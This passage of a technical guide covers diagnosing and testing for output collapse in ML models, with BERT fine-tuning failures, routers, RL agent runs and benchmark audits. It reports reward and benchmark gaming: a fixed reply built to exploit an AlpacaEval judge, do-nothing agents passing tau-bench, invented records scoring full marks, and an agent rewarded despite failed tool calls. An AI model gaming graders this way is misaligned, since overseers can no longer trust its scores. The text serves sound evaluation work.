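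If the loss stays at 0.693, either the network receives the same input for every patient or the updates don't change the weights in a useful way. Printing two patients' inputs exactly as the network receives them checks for identical inputs. Comparing each layer's weights before and after a step, and checking the layer's gradient norm, helps find a problem with the updates.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a network can memorise random labels and would pass even if the code had attached every label to the wrong patient. With that fault, training on the full dataset eventually brings the training loss below that of a constant output, while the loss on new patients rises above it. Severe overfitting produces the same pattern, so someone should also check a few dozen input–label pairs by eye.

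### Repeating the run: the BERT failures

A well-documented case of a stuck optimiser involves BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. When people fine-tuned the large, 24-layer version for a new task on a few thousand labelled examples, runs that differed only in their random seed could produce a good classifier or one no better than always choosing the majority class. The seed affected only the starting weights of the new output layer and the randomness of training, such as the order of the data.

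In *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested the two usual explanations for failed runs, including catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns a new task. The failed models had become worse at predicting words, but mostly because of changes in their top layers. Restoring the original weights of about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the ability. The failed runs also hadn't learned the new task. In ten failed runs on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the training loss stayed near ln 2, or 0.693, which is the loss for a constant output on two equally common classes.

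The other explanation was that the datasets were too small. Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each and trained with 25 seeds. With the usual three passes through the data, many more runs failed. When they trained for as many steps as on the full datasets, only one run failed across all three, so the shorter training had caused the extra failures.

The gradients showed where the failed runs were stuck. In a failed run on RTE, only the top layers had sizeable gradients, and those in the lower layers had almost vanished. A successful run also had small gradients for its first 70 steps, so the two would have been hard to tell apart that early. The successful run's gradients then grew, and by the end they were nearly 100 times larger than the failed run's.

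Part of the cause was a missing line in the optimiser. Adam, the standard optimiser, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam's original design corrects for this by multiplying the step size at step t by

√(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ),

where β₁ and β₂, usually 0.9 and 0.999, set how slowly the averages change. This factor is 0.32 at step 1, 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. BERT's published code left it out, which made the steps more than six times too large at step 10 and three times too large at step 100. Fine-tuning on a small dataset often took fewer than 1,000 steps, so the error lasted for the whole run.

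*Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2020) measured the effect of omitting Adam's bias correction, using 50 seeds on each of four datasets. Without the correction, 48% of the runs on RTE scored below 55% accuracy, close to random guessing. Restoring it greatly reduced the spread between seeds. It made no difference on a large dataset, because most of the training took place after the correction factor had approached 1.

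They then kept the correction and also tried training for longer and giving the top layers new random weights before fine-tuning. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of test accuracy over 20 seeds. QNLI and MNLI are two other language tasks, each cut to 1,000 training examples.

| Dataset | Three passes | Longer training | New top layers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 69.5 ± 2.5 | 72.3 ± 1.9 | 72.6 ± 1.6 | 73.1 ± 1.3 |
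| QNLI | 78.6 ± 2.0 | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 81.9 ± 0.5 | 82.1 ± 0.3 |
| MNLI | 52.2 ± 4.2 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 68.8 ± 0.5 |

Either repair alone gives most of the gain from using both. Longer training can also eventually make up for a missing correction. Mosbach and colleagues likewise found that training longer with a smaller learning rate made results much more stable.

One successful seed is strong evidence that the data, the code and the task are sound. If 48% of runs fail by chance, the probability of three failures in a row is 11% and of five is 2.5%, so five failures suggest something other than bad luck. They still don't prove that the task is impossible, because some settings fail with every seed. Trying a lower learning rate as well helps test whether the settings are the cause.

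### Removing one reward term at a time

When forced answers suggest that the reward caused the collapse, one can look for the responsible term by starting several short runs from a checkpoint before the collapse, each with one term removed. Starting from the collapsed model would reveal little, because most of its groups are degenerate whatever the reward contains. Che and colleagues did this kind of test with a control run that left out the reward from the hard questions.

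Removing one term at a time can miss a cause when two terms each favour the constant output. Suppose the robot from the earlier example, which is 20 steps from a goal worth 10 points, gets a survival bonus of 0.2 points per step and loses 0.6 points for each step it walks.

| Reward | Stand still for 100 steps | Walk to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 20 | 2 |
| Without the survival bonus | 0 | −2 |
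| Without the energy penalty | 20 | 14 |
| Without either | 0 | 10 |

Standing still wins until both terms are gone. The calculation therefore has to cover every combination of terms.

The cause can also lie outside the reward, in which case removing reward terms won't find it. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on four kinds of agent task, including coding and office work, in two runs from the same checkpoint. One run alternated between batches that each contained a single kind of task, and the other mixed all four kinds in every batch. In the alternating run, the reward for office tasks fell to zero by step 25 as the agent's tool calls began to fail, while in the mixed run it stayed stable.

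### When a constant can't be beaten

A router chooses which of several language models should answer a query, ideally sending easy queries to cheap models. Always choosing the same model may be hard to beat. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, trained three routers to choose among four models of different sizes. The smallest model was the correct choice for 79.3% of queries, and routers trained without class weights always chose it. Routers trained on random features or shuffled labels collapsed too, so Garg and Sagtani attribute the collapse entirely to the label frequencies.

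These controls are easy to run, but they can't distinguish useless inputs from a badly placed threshold because they use only the router's top-ranked label. Comparing the router's cross-entropy with that of the constant output, which is 0.725 nats for these labels, would show which one is the cause.

The labels may also favour the constant. They came from a language-model judge, and on one set of multiple-choice questions the judge gave full marks to only 58% of the largest model's answers, although the model had picked the right option 82% of the time. The largest model beat the smallest by 16 points on the judge's marks, compared with 29 on the answer key. The routers learned from a different dataset with no answer key, so how far this affected them is unknown.

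Li, Emelin and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for a constant output in *RouterWorld*, arguing that a collapse can be rational. On tasks with many steps, a large model may be slower at each step but need fewer of them. On a set of household tasks, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, took a median of 18 steps, compared with 50 for the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Li and colleagues describe Qwen3-235B as both the most accurate and the cheapest overall, so a router would have no reason to choose another model.

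Their own results only partly support this. The table covers a pool of three models. With full feedback, the training data included every model's result on each task, while with partial feedback it included the result of only one randomly chosen model.

| Policy | Tasks solved | Chose the fastest model that could solve the task |
|---|---|---|
| Always Qwen3-235B | 68.0% | 38.9% |
| Graph-based router, partial feedback | 68.0% | 38.9% |
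| Fine-tuned embedding router, partial feedback | 78.5% | 57.4% |
| Fine-tuned embedding router, full feedback | 78.1% | 60.0% |

The graph-based router had collapsed onto Qwen3-235B, but another router with the same kind of feedback did much better. Always choosing Qwen3-235B was therefore the most accurate constant policy, but not the best policy overall.

Whether always choosing the same model is acceptable depends on the goal. In a pool of six models, always choosing Qwen3-235B solved 60.4% of tasks, more than any trained router. But it was the fastest suitable choice for only 13.3% of tasks, compared with 39.2% for the best router, and its median time per task was the longest of the six. It is the best option tested if only accuracy matters, and it needs no router, but it is a poor choice if speed matters too.

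*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) proposes a different baseline, a router that picks at random between two well-chosen models. Most commercial routers do worse than this baseline.

*When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) describes routers that collapsed to one model even though cheaper ones would clearly have sufficed. The study tested routers with a spending limit per query on a benchmark of 11 models. As the limit rose, several routers sent nearly every query to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. An ideal router that knew every result and chose the cheapest of equally good answers would have used GPT-4 for less than 20% of queries. The same pattern appeared on the routers' own training queries, so poor generalisation alone does not explain the collapse.

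To find the cause, Lai and colleagues split each model's score into its average over all queries and a part that varied with the query. When two models were equally good, a router based on regression preferred the more expensive one 97.6% of the time. It did so 98.6% of the time using only the averages, and close to 50% of the time using only the varying part. The preference for expensive models was therefore almost independent of the query.

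Deleting the averages often made the routers choose worse models, because the averages also contain information about quality. Lai and colleagues propose keeping the averages and training the router to pick the cheaper model when two are equally good, which the original training objectives did not reward.

Fixing a collapse doesn't always improve performance. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, studied a router inside a language model. Language models normally run each layer once, in order, but this router chooses which layers to skip or repeat for each question. It learned from layer sequences that a search had found to give correct answers.

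Qwen3-8B solved 48.2% of the easiest mathematics problems with the standard layer sequence, while the search found a working sequence for 88.5%. Yet in all six models tested, the router's top choice was always the standard sequence. That sequence made up only 2–7% of the training examples, but 80–90% of the labels for individual layers were "keep". Working sequences differed in which layers they changed, so "keep" was the best guess for each layer considered separately.

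Westerhoff and colleagues tried several ways to fix the collapse on Qwen3-8B, including class weights, focal loss, a new threshold, a penalty on "keep" and giving the standard sequence no weight in training. None raised accuracy above that of the standard sequence. When a change made the router choose other sequences, it lost at least as many correct answers as it gained.

This router did not beat the standard sequence, but that doesn't show the standard sequence is optimal. For 60.5% of the easiest problems, at least one of the router's five top-ranked sequences produced a correct solution, but the router couldn't identify which one to use. The search result of 88.5% is too high a target, though, because the search had access to the correct answers and could keep trying sequences until one happened to work. In a separate multiple-choice test, many of the sequences the search found had exploited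 the position of the correct option, and they did worse than the standard sequence when the researchers shuffled the options.

### Waiting, rolling back or restarting

Waiting makes sense when the outputs have never depended on the inputs, the model can fit a small batch, and training shows some sign of change, such as growing gradients in the lower layers. The wait needs a time limit, and the best guide is how long the plateau lasted in an earlier successful run. A reward that favours a constant output is a reason to stop at once.

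Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint suits a model that used to work. The checkpoint should come from before the decline on the probe set, which may begin long before the reward drops. If the reward or the data caused the collapse, resuming without fixing the cause is likely to make the model collapse again. Restarting from scratch is better when no checkpoint worked or when a fault affected the data from the first step.

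Zhang and colleagues' Maco-RL run needed three rollbacks. The language model that graded the office tasks penalized malformed tool calls too lightly, although the software rejects such calls. At step 93, one attempt got the full reward of 1 even though the software had rejected 90 calls in 144 turns. By step 95, all 256 office attempts used for training contained rejected calls, which affected 94% of turns. The agent was still acting, but most of its actions had no effect.

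The researchers tightened the grading so that only successful calls counted towards completing a task. Each time they resumed, they added another change and kept the earlier ones.

| Resumed from step | Change | Next collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Each malformed call costs 0.1, but the reward can't go below 0 | Step 146 |
| 130 | At most 50 turns instead of 150, and half the response length | Step 187 |
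| 170 | The first malformed call ends the attempt with a reward of 0 | None by step 270 |

Under the first repair, an attempt that would otherwise earn 1 drops to 0 after ten malformed calls, so further errors don't reduce the reward. The final rule closes this gap. The slide-making agent probably turned to status checks because failed calls were penalized. The final rule is even harsher on errors, but here an agent that only avoided them would earn no credit for completing the task.

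The first two repairs seemed to work for 76 and 57 steps before training collapsed again. The last one worked for at least 100 steps, which is encouraging but not much longer. The rollbacks discarded 60 steps of training in total, compared with 430 if training had restarted from the beginning each time.

### A diagnosis from alarm to repair

Suppose a company trains a router to choose between a small language model and a large one. The small model answers 80% of queries well enough, and the large model answers all of them well enough. The penalty is one unit for using the large model instead of the small one, and five for a bad answer. After 2,000 training steps, the router sends every query in the probe set to the small model.

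The router's loss is 0.500 nats, the same as for the best constant prediction. It gives every query a 20% probability of needing the large model, so no threshold can separate the queries. The engineers next train the router on 16 queries, eight that need the large model and eight that don't. After 500 steps the loss is still 0.693 nats, the best a constant prediction can do on an even split, so training longer won't help either.

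The weights do change at every step, so the engineers print two inputs and find that they are identical. Each query comes after a long block of standard instructions, and the code cuts every input off after 512 tokens, before the query begins. The router therefore receives the same text every time, and a constant is the best possible output.

With the instructions removed, the loss on the small batch falls to 0.01. No earlier checkpoint had received a query, so the engineers restart training. In the new run, the loss on held-out queries falls to 0.45 and the ROC area reaches 0.71, but the router still sends 97% of queries to the small model. This time the loss is below that of a constant output, so the problem is the threshold. The large model is worth using when five times the probability of a bad answer exceeds one, meaning the probability is above 20%, but the router has been using a threshold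 of 50%.

| Policy | Queries sent to the large model, of 100 | Bad answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the small model | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Always the large model | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Repaired router, 50% threshold | 3 | 18 | 93 |
| Repaired router, 20% threshold | 41 | 7 | 76 |

Sending 41 queries to the large model at random would still cost 100 units on average, so the whole saving of 24 comes from the router's use of its inputs.

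## Testing for collapse before release

A system needs testing on new data before release, but passing means little if a collapsed system would pass too. The simplest way to check the evaluation first is to run constant outputs and null actions through the whole of it, with the same scoring code, judge and settings as the real system.

### What do-nothing agents score

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran a do-nothing agent on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents that talk to a simulated customer, follow a company's rules and can change its database. The do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

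In some tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. The scoring code compares the final database with the correct one and only sometimes checks for required text in the reply. An agent that never looks anything up also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes.

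The do-nothing agent also looks very consistent. τ-bench can require an agent to pass each task several times in a row, which lowers the score of any agent that sometimes fails. The do-nothing agent scores 38% no matter how many passes the test requires.

Zhu and colleagues report that a do-nothing agent passes about 4.4% of the website tasks in the WebArena benchmark. One reason is that a language-model judge accepts an empty reply when the right answer is "N/A". On BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, a do-nothing agent scores 0%, as it should. Nine of the ten benchmarks they assessed had no published result for a trivial agent.

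Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, repeated the check on τ-bench's retail tasks and found that an empty record of actions passed 5 of 115, or 4.3%. The earlier figure of 6.0% would be about seven tasks. Both audits found the same fault. Neither paper explains the difference in the figures, though the task files may have changed between the audits.

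### Empty submissions and fixed replies

An evaluation can also give credit for an empty submission to a task that requires real work. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a case in WildClawBench, a benchmark of long agent tasks, where an empty submission got full marks. Adding a validity check before grading lowered the score from 1 to 0. An agent that had collapsed to doing nothing could benefit from this fault without any strategy.

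Zhang and colleagues found a similar fault in their own benchmark, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable online service. The scoring code graded a submission's form and the agent's own account of its work. An empty data file with a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1, and a file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct records.

Seven different models submitted identical data and all scored 0.987 because the software around them retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. When the models had to do this work themselves and the scoring code compared their records with the true ones, scores ranged from 0 to 1. The high score is fair for a product that ships with the same software, but it provides almost no information about the model. A release test should therefore cover both the whole product and the model without that software.

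Language-model judges need the same check. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, 2024) submitted one fixed response to all 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each reply with another model's. The response had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. The researchers had designed it to exploit the judge. Ordinary fixed replies that praised their own quality won less than 1% of comparisons, so a model that had collapsed to a stock phrase would probably have failed. These results apply to a 2024 judge, so a team using a newer one has to test constant replies on that judge.

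Some benchmarks now publish the score of a trivial system. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports what an agent would score by responding at random. It consists of ten psychology experiments that agents complete in a web browser. The benchmark counts a missing score as zero, so an agent cannot raise its average by abandoning hard tasks.

Even so, a constant policy can earn part of the score. Completing an experiment is worth at least 15 of the 100 points, and an agent that pressed the same valid key on every trial would count as completing it. Fernandez and colleagues report completion separately from accuracy, which makes such an agent easier to spot. They also removed the screenshots from four tasks to test whether agents used what they saw. Scores fell by 31–53%, whereas a constant policy's scores would not have fallen.

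### Scores as a share of the gap

Once the trivial score is known, it can serve as the zero point of the scale. The adjusted score is

(score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline),

where the baseline is the trivial system's score and the ceiling is the best possible score. A result of 0 means that the system did no better than the baseline, and 1 means that it reached the ceiling.

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) used this formula for a benchmark in which agents must label millions of items on a small budget. If an agent leaves items unlabelled, the benchmark fills them in with uninformative answers. One task is to detect AI-written text, scored by ROC area with a baseline of 0.5. Another is to sort products by relevance to a search, scored by macro-F1, for which the published averages imply a baseline of about 0.20. The table applies the formula to two models on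 these tasks and to the GPT-4o agent on τ-bench, with a ceiling of 1 throughout.

| Task | System | Score | Baseline | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI-written text | Claude Opus 5 | 0.713 | 0.50 | 43% |
| Detecting AI-written text | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Product relevance | Claude Opus 5 | 0.499 | 0.20 | 37% |
| Product relevance | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.198 | 0.20 | 0% |
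| τ-bench airline | GPT-4o agent | 0.35 | 0.38 | −5% |

Neither of GPT-5.6 Sol's raw scores, 0.500 and 0.198, beats an uninformative answer. The adjusted score doesn't show whether an agent delivered useless labels or none, so the evaluation should record missing outputs separately.

The baseline has to be the best trivial system, because a weaker one makes a collapsed model look useful. If 60% of examples are positive, randomly labelling 60% of them "positive" gives an expected F1 of about 0.60, while labelling all of them "positive" gives 0.75. With random labelling as the baseline, the always-positive classifier closes 38% of the gap to a perfect score.

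An adjusted score can also hide a partial collapse. Suppose 38 of 100 airline tasks require no change to the database and 62 require one. An agent that passes all 38 and half of the 62 scores 69%, halfway between the 38% that an agent would score by doing nothing and a perfect score. An agent that passes 19 of the 38 and 50 of the 62 also scores 69%. But the first agent fails half the tasks that require action, so it may have partly collapsed into doing nothing. Reporting the two pass rates separately shows the difference, as reporting recall for each class does for a classifier.

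### How many harmless prompts to test

A test that finds no refusals doesn't prove that the refusal rate is zero. If a model refuses harmless prompts at rate r, the chance of seeing no refusals in n independent prompts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 300 prompts, the limit is 0.99%. The table gives the limits for other results.

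| Harmless prompts | Refusals | Upper limit on the refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 5 | 3.5% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Requiring no refusals in 300 harmless prompts is harsh on good models, because a model that refuses one in a thousand would fail 26% of the time. Testing 475 prompts and allowing one refusal gives the same 1% limit on the refusal rate, and that model would fail only 8% of the time.

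These limits assume that the prompts are independent and resemble what users will send, unlike the deliberately tricky ones in XSTest. Three hundred prompts made by rewording 30 originals may provide little more evidence than the originals alone.

### Measuring recall on a rare class

If 1% of patients are ill, a random test set of 1,000 contains about ten ill patients, and could contain as few as four. If the classifier finds nine of ten, its true recall could be from about 55% to nearly 100%. Narrowing that range to 85% to 94% takes about 200 ill patients, or a random test set of about 20,000.

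Deliberately adding ill patients, as in a probe set, takes fewer resources. Suppose the set has 200 ill patients and 800 healthy ones, and we test the competent classifier from the earlier example, which has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 180 ill patients and 40 healthy ones, so its precision on this set is 180/220, or 82%, which is far higher than it would be in practice.

Reweighting corrects this by giving each patient a weight equal to the real share of their class divided by its share of the test set. The weight is 0.01/0.20 = 0.05 for an ill patient and 0.99/0.80 = 1.24 for a healthy one. The 180 correct flags then count as 9 and the 40 false alarms as 49.5, so precision is 9/58.5, or 15%. Recall and specificity do not change.

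Testing more ill patients makes the recall estimate more certain but does little for the precision estimate, because precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. With 40 false alarms among 800 healthy patients, the true false-alarm rate could be between about 3.6% and 6.7%, which puts precision between about 12% and 20%. Narrowing these ranges requires testing more healthy patients.

The added patients also have to be typical of those the system will be used on. If they all come from one specialist hospital, a classifier that relies on differences between scanners could have excellent recall in the test but zero recall in use.

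### Collapse within one group

A model can collapse for one language, topic or user group and still score well on average. Suppose a chatbot refuses 1% of harmless requests in every language, and a new version refuses every request in Swahili. If Swahili makes up 1% of the test prompts, the overall refusal rate rises only from 1% to about 2%. In a random sample of 300 prompts, you would expect about six refusals instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

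A test that covers each group separately can find a severe collapse with few prompts. One option is to send ten harmless prompts in each of 100 languages, 1,000 in total, and investigate any language with three or more refusals. If the model refuses half of all requests in a language, this rule catches it 95% of the time. If the model refuses 1% of requests in every language, the chance of even one false alarm across all 100 is about 1%. Detecting smaller differences between groups requires larger samples.

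A classifier can score well overall even when its output is constant within every group. Suppose one clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill, and another has 9,000, of whom 90 are ill. A classifier gives everyone at the first clinic a 20% probability of illness and everyone at the second 1%. Its output depends only on the clinic, yet its ROC area over all patients is 0.80. Calculating the area separately for each clinic reveals the problem, because it is 0.50 at both.

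Averages over repeated runs can hide failures too. With the extra software removed, GPT-4o averaged 0.805 over 50 runs of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, but some runs scored 0. The researchers repeated one task 30 times to find out why. Every run began with a request for page 0, which doesn't exist because the pages start at 1. In 14 runs, GPT-4o eventually tried page 1 and solved the task. In the other 16, it sent the same request four to nine times and then submitted an empty result.

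The service's error message wrongly indicated that a retry might work, so the model was not entirely at fault. Still, a user would have seen the agent repeat a useless action and then give up. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, averaged 0.924 and never scored below 0.787. Reporting the worst run and the share of empty results alongside the average makes this kind of failure visible.

### A release checklist

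The pass marks below are starting points. A team should set stricter ones where a failure would do more harm, and should finalize them before seeing the results.

| Test | Pass mark | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Run constant outputs, empty submissions and a do-nothing agent through the evaluation | Each gets the score calculated in advance, and empty work gets no credit where the task requires action | The scoring is faulty, so no other result is reliable yet |
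| Compare the system with the best trivial system | The lower end of the system's 95% range is above the trivial score | There is no good evidence that the system is better than a constant |
| Shuffle the inputs among the test cases | The score falls to about the level of guessing | The outputs ignore the inputs, or the labels are leaking |
| Measure recall on at least 200 cases of each class | Every class meets its target | The threshold is wrong, or the scores have collapsed |
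| Send everyday harmless requests | No refusals in 300, or at most one in 475 | The refusal rate may be above 1%; check the model and any separate safeguards |
| Send harmful requests to the same version | The share of safe replies meets its target | The low refusal rate may come from complying with everything |
| Ask questions the model can and can't answer | It abstains much more often on those it can't answer | Abstention doesn't depend on the question |
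| Give an agent tasks that require a change and tasks that don't | Both pass rates meet their targets | If only the tasks that require a change fail, the agent may be doing nothing |
| Test the model without software that retries or fills in answers | It still beats the trivial system | The surrounding software may be hiding a collapsed model |
| Send ten harmless requests for each language, topic and user group | Fewer than three refusals or empty replies in each | The model may have collapsed for that group |
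| Calculate a classifier's ROC area within each site or group | The lower end of the 95% range is above 0.5 in each | The classifier may be recognising the group instead of the case |
| Run each agent task at least ten times | No run ends in an empty result or a repeated useless action | The agent sometimes collapses, even if its average is good |
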